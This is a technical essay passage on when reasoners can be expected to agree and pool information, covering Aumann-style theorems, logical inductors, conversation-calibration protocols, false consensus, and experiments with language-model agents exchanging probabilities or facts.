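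A forecaster's good record can also mislead. Jessica (2024), in *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, notes that Bayesian reasoning implies calibration and asks when calibration implies a Bayesian use of information. Calibration doesn't always imply this. For example, a forecaster who knows that it rains on 30 per cent of days and says "30 per cent" every morning will be calibrated, but Alice would learn nothing from him about tomorrow.

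### Uncertainty about mathematics

Alice and Bob can also disagree when they have made the same observations. Suppose they are asked whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Bob has computed the digit and is certain of the answer, while Alice hasn't had time to and gives a probability of 10 per cent. Aumann's model can't represent her opinion, because the digit is the same in every possible state, so a perfect Bayesian with any prior gives the claim a probability of 0 or 1 from the start.

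One response, which Cowen and Hanson mention, is to add "impossible possible states", in which mathematical falsehoods hold. Alice could then consider ten states, one for each value of the digit, although nine are logically impossible. Running the calculation rules out those nine, just as an observation would. Aumann's theorem can then apply to mathematical questions if the reasoners share a prior over the impossible states as well. This blurs Hanson's distinction between information and computation, because the result of a calculation now counts as information.

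In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) instead consider a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. They treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so at a probability of 0.5 anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents.

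The traders in this market are programs, and the time each may compute on day n before placing its orders grows at most as a power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and would make 50 cents a day from then on. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that generates theorems.

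The price of every sentence in such a market must converge. Suppose a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy each time it was low and sell each time it was high, making at least 20 cents per cycle without end. No trader can exploit the market, so the swings must eventually stop. (The full proof needs a trader whose orders change smoothly with the price, but the idea is the same.) By similar arguments, the limits form a single probability distribution over logically consistent worlds. Sentences that the process proves end up at 1, and those it refutes end up at 0.

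A logical inductor can also recognise patterns long before it can check individual cases. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the nth digit is a 7, for large n. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to assign them high probabilities promptly, however long their proofs are.

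These results ensure that two logical inductors with the same theorem-proving process eventually agree about every claim the process settles, though they may never agree about the others. The market can value a trader's shares without a proof, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains. It values them in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far, so a sentence that nobody can prove or refute can keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The definition doesn't fix that probability, so one inductor could settle at 0.3 and another at 0.6 without either being exploitable.

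Two logical inductors need not agree by any particular day, even on claims that the process settles. A logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its prices on any finite number of days, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited time. Two inductors could therefore price the same provable claim at 1 cent and 99 cents for the first billion days and still satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how fast the probabilities converge.

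If Alice and Bob have unequal computing budgets, their prices may differ at any given moment even if they run exactly the same algorithm. A day is a step in the calculation, so the faster machine will be on a later day. Alice might be on day 10 when Bob is on day 10,000, and the theorems put no limit on how far apart their prices are.

No program can calculate, for every claim in ordinary arithmetic, a day after which Alice is sure to be within 0.1 of Bob, however far ahead he is. If one could, Alice could run the inductor to that day and look at the price, which would be at least 0.9 for a provable claim and at most 0.1 for a refutable one. This would give her a method that always finishes and never confuses provable claims with refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no such method exists.

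Alice may still have a good reason to defer. Logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones, and if Bob runs the same algorithm on the same theorems, his beliefs today are the ones she will reach later. But this trust is guaranteed only in the long run, so she may not have learned it by day 10. If Bob's extra computing has produced a proof, he can send her that instead. She can check it line by line, usually with far less work than it took to find, without knowing anything about his track record.

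## Using calibration in place of a shared prior

Records of past cases can replace the shared prior, as well as show whose calculations to trust. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth prove an agreement theorem for two parties who need not be Bayesians or know anything about each other's evidence. Each party only has to avoid one kind of repeated error, which a trained model can learn to do with little computation. But the theorem's guarantee applies only over a long series of cases, not to any single one.

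The motivating example is a doctor working with a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

### Conversation calibration

Ordinary calibration is too weak to produce agreement. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and Alice forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every morning. Bob reads a barometer and forecasts 0.5 on half of the days and 0.1 on the rest. If it rains on half of his 0.5 days and a tenth of his 0.1 days, both are calibrated, yet they can disagree every morning forever.

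Conversation calibration rules this out by considering both numbers together. Take the days on which Bob said 0.5 and Alice then said 0.3. It rained on half of them, so her number was too low by 0.2 on average. A conversation-calibrated speaker is right on average within every such group. In symbols, for every round k and every pair of values v and v′,

sum of (v − yₜ) = 0,

where the sum covers the days t on which the conversation reached round k, the speaker said v and the other party had just said v′. The outcome yₜ lies between 0 and 1. In practice, the parties sort each other's numbers into buckets, and the theorem tolerates small errors.

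A perfect Bayesian would be right on average given the whole conversation so far, which is far harder to check than being right on average given only a pair of numbers. If each number falls into one of ten buckets, a pair has 100 possible combinations, while a conversation of six numbers has a million, most of which would hardly ever occur.

### One day of the protocol

Alice and Bob consider a new case each day, such as a patient. Suppose Alice is the diagnostic model, which sees test results, and Bob is the doctor, who examines the patient. Alice first gives her probability that the patient has a certain disease, say 0.7. Bob considers her number, his own evidence and the record of earlier days, and answers 0.4. If ε is 0.1, they haven't agreed yet, so Alice gives a new number. They take turns until one number is within ε of the number before it. Then both learn whether the patient had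 the disease before the next case.

If both reasoners are conversation-calibrated over a long enough series of days, they agree to within ε on all but a share δ of the days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 rounds. Aaronson proved the same limit for Bayesians, but his δ is a probability under a prior that may be wrong, while here it is a share of the days that actually occur. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the cases.

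### Why longer conversations bring more accuracy

Suppose that on 100 days Alice said 0.7 and Bob answered 0.4. Because Bob is conversation-calibrated, the patient had the disease on 40 of those days. The mean squared error of Alice's number is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33, and that of Bob's is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4. This holds for any pair of numbers, so when the two numbers differ by at least ε, the later one has a mean squared error at least ε² lower.

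Each round therefore lowers the mean squared error over all days by at least δε² while at least a fraction δ of the days remain unsettled. As in Aaronson's proof, this means there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds, although his proof averages over possible states and this one over days.

The argument also gives a minimum gain in accuracy. If 5 per cent of the conversations are still going after 100 rounds, the mean squared error has fallen by at least about 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 since the parties' first numbers. Forcing two models to keep talking can't produce this gain, because calibrated parties keep disagreeing only while each new number is more accurate than the last. A long conversation is therefore a sign that they had a lot to correct.

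### Several numbers, or only a recommendation

Sometimes the parties must estimate d numbers, such as the probabilities of d diseases. Each party must then be conversation-calibrated on every number separately. The total squared error can start as high as d, so the limit on rounds becomes d/(ε²δ). For ten diseases that is 20,000 rounds, far more than most doctors would be willing to do.

The parties can instead exchange only recommended actions, such as a treatment or a further test. They need a common utility function, which scores each action between 0 and 1 depending on the outcome. Each party privately predicts the outcome and recommends the action with the highest expected score. They agree when each expects the other's recommendation to score within ε of the best action. Calibration now requires a speaker's predictions to be right on average over the days when she recommended one particular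 action right after the other party recommended another.

The limit is now about 1/(εδ), or 200 rounds, however many numbers describe the outcome. If Bob expects his recommendation to score 0.1 more than Alice's, and his predictions are right on average on such days, switching to his action gains 0.1 on average. By contrast, when two probabilities differ by 0.1, switching to the better one lowers the squared error by only 0.01.

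The proof of this limit appears to have a gap. It assumes a gain of ε on every unsettled day, which is correct if the current speaker considers the last recommendation more than ε worse than their own. But under the published rule, a conversation can also continue because the previous speaker would reject the new recommendation, judging by an earlier prediction, and the gain may then be smaller. The parties can avoid the problem by stopping as soon as the current speaker accepts the last recommendation, since both then accept the same action.

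Exchanging only actions can also lead to worse decisions, as an example from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, shows. Alice sees two random signs, b₁ and b₃, each +1 or −1, and Bob sees a third, b₂. One of two actions is right, and the probability that it is the first is

1/2 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average to zero for her, and she recommends the first action whenever b₁ is +1. Bob can infer b₁ from this, but his term is too small to outweigh hers, so he repeats her recommendation whatever he has seen, and she learns nothing from him. In a quarter of cases, when b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, the other action is better. If they exchange probabilities in such a case and b₁ is +1, Alice says 0.70 and Bob says 0.55. She can then work out b₂, so she lowers her probability to 0.45 and changes her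 recommendation.

### Converting an existing model

Any model that outputs predictions can take part without retraining. The converter in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* keeps the model's first prediction unchanged. For each later round and each bucket of Bob's last prediction, it runs a separate routine that picks Alice's next prediction based on past outcomes. For example, one routine handles all the days on which Bob's prediction in round 2 was between 0.4 and 0.5. It searches a fine grid from 0 to 1 for the point where its past errors change from too low to too high, then outputs a number next to that point.

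This simple rule works against any sequence of outcomes. If the routine is given the number of days, T, in advance, shifting its numbers by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. Over 10,000 days that is at most 201, or about 0.02 a day on average.

After the first round, however, the routines never use the patient's test results again. Suppose Bob is already conversation-calibrated. When he says 0.4, the patient has the disease 40 per cent of the time, so Alice's routine learns to answer about 0.4 and they agree in the third round. Following Bob's number does little harm, because it already reflects hers.

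If Bob ignores Alice's number, the same routine can make a good prediction worse. Suppose half of the patients have the disease, Alice's model is always right and opens with 0 or 1, and Bob always says 0.5. Half of the patients had the disease when Bob said 0.5, so Alice's routine changes her answer to 0.5, and the two agree at the expense of a perfect prediction. Alice meets the condition throughout, but Bob doesn't, because the patient always has the disease on days when she says 1 and he says 0.5. An engineer therefore has to check both sides, including any human, before relying on the theorem's accuracy guarantee.

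### More than two parties

With n parties, one acts as a hub. For each other party, the hub must be right on average given its own number and that party's latest number. The others need to be calibrated only with respect to the hub. They finish when every number is within ε/2 of the hub's, which puts any two within ε of each other. Because the hub's condition treats each party separately, ten buckets and nine other parties give it 90 buckets to track, rather than a billion possible combinations of the nine numbers.

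*Tractable Agreement Protocols* gives a limit of 2n/(ε²δ) messages. Its proof establishes an improvement for each full turn around the group but then counts one for every message, so it seems to support only a weaker limit of about 4n²/(ε²δ). For ten parties, with ε and δ as before, this raises the limit from 40,000 messages to 800,000. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes an arrangement with much less communication, in which each agent in a network learns once, fixes its model and passes its predictions on.

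### Many cases, with outcomes that arrive

For two converted models, the proof needs a number of days of order 1/(ε⁶δ³) to guarantee agreement within 2/(ε²δ) rounds. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 8 billion days, or about 110 trillion with the constants in the proof. Even ε = δ = 1/4 requires 3.6 billion days with those constants. This is still far better than Aaronson's simulation of Bayesians, where 1/(ε⁶δ³) appears in the exponent. These figures hold even if an adversary picks the outcomes, so ordinary data may need far fewer days. Exchanging recommendations requires fewer days here too, of order 1/(ε²δ²) times a factor that grows quickly with the number of actions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 1/(ε²δ²) is 40,000, and the total for two actions and one uncertain event is about 1.3 million days, ignoring constants.

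The parties also have to see the outcomes, though not necessarily right away. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, studied a broader family of calibration conditions and allowed for delayed outcomes, such as when a doctor learns the truth only at a follow-up visit. In one of their examples, the total error over T cases is of order √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays, counted in cases. For 10,000 cases with prompt results, this is about 0.01 per case, ignoring constants. If every result comes 100 cases late, D is a million and the error rises to about 0.1 per case. The error per case shrinks to zero as long as D grows more slowly than T². If all the results arrive only at the very end, D grows as fast as T², and the bound no longer guarantees that the error per case shrinks.

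A decision can prevent its result from being observed. For example, a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Farina and Perdomo's solution is to choose a small share of cases at random, make predictions that lead to a loan in those cases, and give the results extra weight. If two subsystems disagree about which of two research plans is better, the equivalent would be to carry out the less favoured plan occasionally. That is reasonable for small experiments but not for a plan that takes a year.

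The theorem gives no assurance about a decision made only once, since a share δ of cases may stay unsettled and this could be one of them. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* derives a limit for single conversations, but only between Bayesians with a correct shared prior, which is the assumption calibration was meant to replace. Such reasoners would be conversation-calibrated over an imaginary series of cases drawn from that prior, and the real case is no more likely than any other in the series to need a long conversation.

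Past cases are a more practical substitute. In *Collaborative Prediction*, a follow-up about pooling information, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also train both parties on a batch of cases from one unknown distribution. The training helps with a new decision only if that decision resembles the past cases. A year-long research plan may not resemble them, but parts of it might, such as predicting whether an experiment will finish on time. Two subsystems could build up a record on those parts, but this would not guarantee that they agree about the plan as a whole.

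### A test on language models

Shi and colleagues tested the idea with pairs of language-model agents in six-by-six mazes. Each agent saw a random half of the cells, and together they saw the whole maze. Before every move, the agents sent each other two messages apiece, then took the move that the last speaker considered most likely to be right. One wrong move ended the attempt. Shi and colleagues ran four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4) on 30 mazes, ten times each.

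The agents sent each other either a proposed move or their probabilities for the four directions. Sending probabilities instead of moves helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly and did not help the other three models. Shi and colleagues then trained a small neural network on 100 mazes to correct each agent's probabilities, using those probabilities and the other agent's most recent ones. The correction lowered the conversation-calibration error of all four models. After four messages, their average success rates were at least double those with uncorrected probabilities.

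Part of the gain came simply from steering agents away from up and left, since the right move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. A crude rule that did only this worked about as well as the network for GPT-5.4-nano, but for GPT-5 the network did slightly better than the rule after several messages. Newer models have since surpassed all four models. The experiment also doesn't test the limits of 2,000 and 200 rounds, because it measured success in mazes, not how often the agents agreed.

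A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that the other side's last forecast matters. Shi and colleagues trained small models on the mazes, then distorted their confidence and pulled each forecast towards the previous speaker's. Success fell as the conversation went on. A correction based on both the current forecast and the previous one restored nearly all of the lost performance.

Longer messages did not solve the problem. When GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano passed on its full response instead of corrected probabilities, the pair almost never solved a maze. Yet GPT-5.4-nano alone solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it could see the whole map.

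## Checking that agreement has pooled what each side knows

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the two results differ. Each says 1/2, since the other's coin is as likely to match as not. Each would have said 1/2 after either result, so neither learns anything from the other's announcement, however often they repeat it. Yet if Alice told Bob that she had tossed heads, he would know whether the results differ. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, because the two agree while knowledge that would change their answer stays unshared.

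Alice and Bob meet all the conditions for agreement. They share a prior, their opinions are common knowledge, and they have made no errors. They are also conversation-calibrated, because over many pairs of tosses the results differ half the time. As in Aumann's proof, their shared opinion reflects only what is common knowledge, which here is just the prior. Collina and colleagues point out that researchers have known since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 1982 paper that agreement need not pool information. Later work has looked for kinds of evidence for which it does.

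### Evidence that is independent given the truth

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 1/2, and Alice and Bob each read a separate sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. The sensors err independently. If both indicate a fault, Alice and Bob each start with a 0.7 probability that the machine is faulty. When Alice announces her number, Bob can infer her reading, so he raises his estimate to 0.49/0.58 = 0.845. When he announces that, she can infer his reading and raises hers to the same value. They would have reached the same estimate by comparing readings.

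Their matching numbers at the start were a coincidence, since different readings would have put one at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. The results below concern agreement on average over everything the two might have seen, so a single pair of equal estimates doesn't count as agreement in this sense.

Kong and Schoenebeck proved that a false consensus cannot arise if the evidence is independent given the truth. The sensors meet this condition, because someone who already knows whether the machine is faulty learns nothing about Bob's reading from Alice's. The coins don't meet it, even though the tosses are independent of each other, because someone who knows that the results differ can work out Bob's from Alice's.

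The proof measures how much a piece of evidence reduces uncertainty about the answer, in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds starts with one bit of uncertainty. One sensor reading provides 0.119 bits on average, and the two together provide 0.219, slightly less than twice as much. One coin toss provides no information about the answer, but the two together provide a whole bit. When pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, together they never provide more than the sum of what each provides alone, and this remains so after any exchange of messages. If the private evidence of each of n reasoners would provide at most ε bits given everything said so far, then at most nε bits remain unpooled. For ten reasoners and ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 bits.

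This holds for any conversation in which the reasoners take turns, even if they announce only rough summaries of their estimates. If they announce exact probabilities, one round is enough to pool everything.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, require that Alice's evidence lower the mean squared error less for someone who already has Bob's evidence than for someone who doesn't. Alice's sensor reading lowers the error by 0.040 for someone with no reading and by 0.029 for someone who has Bob's. Her coin toss, however, lowers it by 0 for someone who knows neither toss and by 0.25 for someone who knows Bob's.

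The condition must hold in every situation that a conversation could lead to, as one of their examples shows. Alice and Bob see the same coin toss, each gets a private bit, and both estimate the probability that their bits differ. The bits match 90 per cent of the time after heads and differ 90 per cent of the time after tails. Both say 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, so they always agree, even though the two bits together would show whether they differ.

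At the outset, this evidence has diminishing returns. What Alice knows lowers the error by 0.16 for someone who knows nothing, but by only 0.09 for someone who knows what Bob knows, because most of its value lies in the coin toss they both saw. Once that toss is common knowledge, though, Alice's bit lowers the error only when combined with Bob's, and then by 0.09. Two subsystems that have read the same report could be in a similar position. Most of their success may come from the report, even if they fail to combine the details that each alone has.

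If the condition holds everywhere, agreement implies accuracy, which here means that each estimate is close to the one Alice and Bob would reach by sharing all their evidence. If they nearly agree, Bob can predict the narrow range that contains Alice's estimate, so learning the range would hardly change his. Within that range, the rest of Alice's evidence barely changes her estimate, and by diminishing returns it would change Bob's even less.

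The general guarantee is weak. If ε is a quarter of the mean squared gap between the two estimates, each estimate's mean squared error is at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee a typical error of at most 0.1, Alice and Bob would have to agree to within about 0.00006. Frongillo and colleagues also show that a single exchange does far better. If Alice and Bob each round their first estimate to the nearest 0.1 and announce it, which takes four bits each, the typical error is at most 0.1. When evidence violates the condition slightly, the extra squared error is no larger than the violation.

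Diminishing returns also limit the problem of temporary agreement. Once two reasoners agree closely enough, they can't move far apart later in the conversation.

Squared error is a poor measure for rare disasters. If Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 billion and Bob at 1 in 100, the squared difference between their estimates is only 0.0001. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend both Aaronson's agreement result and their own accuracy result to other measures, including one under which this disagreement is large.

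### When one side can always improve alone

Collina and colleagues use a condition called weak learning, which doesn't involve a prior. Each side has a set of models that use only its own evidence, and a third set, the joint models, uses both sides' evidence. Whenever some joint model predicts better than a constant guess, at least one side must have a model that also does. That model's improvement over the constant guess can be much smaller than the joint model's, but the condition must hold for every possible distribution of cases.

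Suppose Alice knows a house's floor area, Bob knows its distance from the city centre, and they predict its price with straight-line formulas. If neither number is correlated with price, no weighted sum of the two is either. So whenever a weighted sum predicts better than a constant guess, Alice or Bob can do so alone. Predicting whether two fair coin tosses match fails this test if the joint models can multiply the results, scored as 1 for heads and −1 for tails, because the product predicts a match perfectly while each toss alone is useless.

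Each side must also meet a condition slightly stronger than conversation calibration. For any pair of numbers, in the cases where Bob gave the first and Alice replied with the second, none of Alice's own models should have predicted better than she did. If both sides meet this condition, their conversation reaches predictions at least as accurate as the best joint model's.

When perfect Bayesians share a prior, their agreed estimate is therefore at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of both sides' evidence, whatever that prior is. But this guarantee can be weak. In the coin example, the best weighted sum of the two tosses is the constant 1/2, which is what Alice and Bob agreed on.

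### Agreeing at once on a poor decision

Bedaywi and colleagues measured how much value reasoners with a common interest can lose through a false consensus. In their setting, Alice and Bob exchange messages, then Charlie, the onlooker with no evidence of his own, chooses an action, and all three receive the same reward. The communication complexity, CC, is the smallest number of bits Alice and Bob must exchange for Charlie to always be able to choose the best action.

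In one game, Alice and Bob each receive a random whole number from 0 to 31, and Charlie must name the remainder when their sum is divided by 32. A correct answer earns 1 point if it is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Given only her own number, Alice considers every remainder equally likely, so the small bonus makes 0 her best choice, and the same is true for Bob. They agree on 0 immediately, exchanging more recommendations doesn't change this, and they are right 1 time in 32. If each sent their 5-bit number instead, Charlie would always be right. No shorter protocol achieves this, so the communication complexity (CC) is 10 bits, and agreement earns about 2^(−CC/2) = 1/32 of the available value.

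Exchanging probabilities would be no better, because Alice considers all 32 remainders equally likely whatever her number is.

This is roughly the worst possible outcome for two reasoners. Bedaywi and colleagues proved that if rewards are never negative and no further exchange of recommendations could change the agreed action, that action earns at least 2^(−CC/2) of the best value. The outcome can be worse with more reasoners. If three of them hold such numbers, and Charlie must name the remainders for the first two numbers and for the last two, the agreed action succeeds only once in 1,024 times.

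Some conversations do escape a false consensus, but very slowly. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a number from 1 to 100. The two numbers are either equal or adjacent, and Charlie must say which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each adjacent pair. Someone who holds 50 gives "equal" a probability of 1.5/3.5, or 43 per cent, and recommends "different". Only someone who holds 1 or 100 recommends "equal", because those numbers have just one neighbour.

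If Alice and Bob both hold 50, their first recommendations agree and are wrong. They learn only that neither holds 1 or 100, which leaves the same problem with numbers from 2 to 99. It takes about 50 rounds before one of them has a number at the end of the remaining range and changes their recommendation. Stating probabilities wouldn't speed this up, since anyone whose number isn't at an end says 43 per cent. So lasting agreement can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations. Alice and Bob could settle the matter with two bits by each saying whether their number is odd or even, since the numbers are equal exactly when the answers match.

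### Looking for a short, useful message

Bedaywi and colleagues propose replacing the exchange of recommendations with fixed yes-or-no questions about each side's evidence. An algorithm uses the shared prior and the table of rewards to produce a list of sets of observations for each side. Alice and Bob each report which of their own sets contain their observation, and Charlie picks the action with the highest average reward given their answers. In the game with adjacent numbers, each side would need only one set, the even numbers.

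The algorithm chooses the sets so that replacing exact rewards with averages over observations that give the same answers changes the problem only slightly. For any action, any group of Alice's possible observations and any group of Bob's, this replacement changes the action's contribution to the average reward from those cases by at most ε. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² sets, however many observations there are.

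If some protocol of CC bits achieves a certain value, this one comes within δ of it using a number of bits of order

2^CC · min(m, 2^CC) / δ²,

where m is the number of actions. For the adjacent numbers, with CC = 2, m = 2 and δ = 0.1, that is 800 bits, ignoring constants. Alice and Bob could state their numbers outright in 7 bits each. At this tolerance, the formula promises a saving only if each observation takes hundreds of bits to describe. But the algorithm's running time grows as a power of the number of possible observations, so it couldn't finish in such a case. I would take the result as evidence that short, useful messages are possible in principle, and wouldn't expect to run the algorithm as it stands.

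Finding the best short message is hard in general. In one example, Alice and Bob each receive a town on a map. The two towns are either the same or joined by a road, and Charlie must say which. If Alice and Bob share a colouring of the map in which no road joins two towns of the same colour, Alice can send her town's colour and Bob can reply whether his matches. The adjacent numbers are towns along a single road, with odd and even as the two colours. Any protocol that always gives the right answer also yields such a colouring, and finding one with few colours is known to be hard. Bedaywi and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfect protocol with fewer than about 2^CC/4 bits. For CC = 10, that is 256 bits.

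Choosing messages at random doesn't help either. In some games where Alice observes one of a million numbers, she can send Charlie one well-chosen bit and he will be right every time. If she instead sorts the numbers at random into 1,024 groups and tells him which group contains her number, which takes 10 bits, he is right at most 52 per cent of the time on average.

Agreement works well when the evidence meets the weak-learning condition, and reasoners can always summarise such evidence in fairly short messages. For example, suppose there are two actions and the best score is 1. If one side can always gain at least 0.05 by using its own evidence while the score is 0.9 or lower, then 36 bits are enough to reach 0.9.

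### An experiment with probabilities and facts

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested language-model agents on problems whose ideal answers could be calculated exactly. They mainly used the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5, and repeated some tests with a small Gemma model. In one arrangement, the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them. In another, the agents or a fixed rule selected facts, a program copied these word for word, and a final model read them and answered.

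Reporting probabilities worked well when the agents had separate sensors. Each of three agents had a sensor that was right 70 per cent of the time, and all three saw the result of a shared inspection. Suppose the inspection alone makes a fault 75 per cent likely, which is odds of 3 to 1. An agent whose own sensor also indicates a fault then reports odds of 7 to 1. If all three do so, multiplying their odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, or 97 per cent. With this correction, both Qwen models recovered the ideal answer in all 32 test patterns. Simple averaging and multiplying the odds without the correction both did worse.

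The other tasks required the agents to combine facts. The larger Qwen model had these results:

| Task | What the agents knew | Correct using probabilities | Correct using facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the connector match? | One knew the type ordered, the other the type delivered | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Does the product meet the order? | The same, plus capacity and temperature | 44 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
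| Does this error code require service? | One had the manual, the other had the code | 52 of 100 | 74 of 100, or 100 of 100 if the code came first |

The connector task is the coin example in another form, because each agent correctly reports 50 per cent whatever it knows. In the second task, the score of 44 out of 60 is about what someone would get by always answering "no", which by my calculation is right in 46 of the 64 possible combinations. The models had reported the exact probabilities that their evidence supported, so better forecasting by each agent would not have raised the score.

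To check this explanation, Chu and Shen gave each of two agents a noisy sensor and half of a code that was useful only when the halves were combined. They then varied how informative the code was and calculated in advance how much accuracy the agents would lose by exchanging only probabilities. On a scale where always answering 1/2 receives a penalty of 0.693, the larger model's actual loss was within 0.020 of the prediction in all nine versions.

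The manual posed a different problem because its holder didn't know which entry mattered. A fixed rule sent entries in order, but only seven fit within the limit of 64 tokens (word fragments). Those seven included the right entry in 29 of 100 cases. The rule still produced 74 correct answers, the rest of them lucky guesses. When the larger model chose which entries to send, the right one arrived only 19 times. Both Qwen models solved every case when the code was sent first. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods got all 100 right.

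Asking first was unnecessary when the whole manual fitted into a compact message. Chu and Shen packed manuals of 16 and 64 entries into short strings of symbols, and the larger model answered all 50 test cases correctly. With 1,024 entries, the packed manual still fitted within a limit of 256 tokens, but the model got only 22 of 25 cases right with a small reasoning allowance. It got all 25 with a larger one. Sending the code first also gave 25 out of 25. It delivered far fewer tokens but took about eight times as much computation as reading the whole manual with the smaller reasoning allowance.

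Some failures were more basic, with agents leaving out necessary information. The Gemma model omitted the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first then gave no benefit. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived. When the Qwen models discussed orders in turn under the 64-token limit, every wrong answer came after an agent had left out a necessary fact. The instructions limited the first speaker to two facts, although three were relevant.

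These were small models working on artificial problems, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. But the loss from exchanging only probabilities would remain even for a perfect reasoner, because it follows from how the evidence is divided. The experiment probably understates the difficulty of exchanging facts, because a program copied them exactly and the agents could not misstate them.

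### Choosing what to exchange

I would exchange facts rather than only estimates whenever the other side can read them without too much computation. An estimate can't contain more information about the question than the evidence behind it, and it may contain none. Facts are especially important when the answer depends on whether two things fit together, or when one side's evidence determines which of the other's facts are relevant. If there are too many facts to send, the side with the question should ask first, and someone should check that the question arrived.

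Sharing estimates is a reasonable substitute for sharing evidence when each side's evidence is informative on its own, as with separate measurements of the same quantity. It may also be the only option when the evidence is hard to put into words, such as a doctor's impression of a patient. The reasoners should then say which evidence they have in common, so that nobody counts it twice.

Recommended actions usually reveal less than estimates, because many different estimates lead to the same recommendation. Exchanging recommendations makes sense when the estimates would be too long to send, for example because the outcome has hundreds of parts, and when at least one side can usually see from its own evidence how to improve a poor choice.

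An engineer can test the choice on past cases by giving one reader both sides' evidence and comparing its accuracy with that of the agreed answers. If the reader is clearly more accurate, the conversation left out something useful. If it isn't, the reader may have failed to use the evidence, as Qwen sometimes did with the long manual, so the test is worth repeating with more computing time.

When a test isn't possible, the reasoners can at least tell each other what their estimates depend on. Suppose one subsystem knows which version of a program a plan requires, another knows which version is installed, and both give the plan a 50 per cent chance of working. They should compare version numbers before treating their agreement as a reason to go ahead or give up.

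## Testing whether language-model agents agree

Groups of language-model agents often settle on a wrong answer even when they hold all the necessary facts between them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while the facts that pointed to the better one were scattered among individual agents.

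Each model went through 400 such episodes. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, at least three of the four agents voted for the better option after the discussion in about 85 per cent of episodes. With the other Claude models, this happened in only 17 to 36 per cent, although a coin toss would pick the better option half the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the agents could judge the evidence once they had it.

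Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose discussions converge on what everyone already knows. Someone who knows a fact the others don't either never mentions it or drops it once a consensus has formed. The agents succeed only if the one with such a fact sees that it matters and the others give it more weight than the apparent consensus.

Making agents more trusting would make them easier to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped enough to expose the lies. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

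### Why groups miss the unshared facts

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They gave 65 tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, ten times each. Groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts.

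In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that both places are well prepared. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, though it has a driveway too. Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
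- A fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. As with the part numbers in Chu and Shen's experiment, each fact is of little use without the other fact in its pair. But these agents could talk freely, so they could have avoided a false consensus by listing what they knew.

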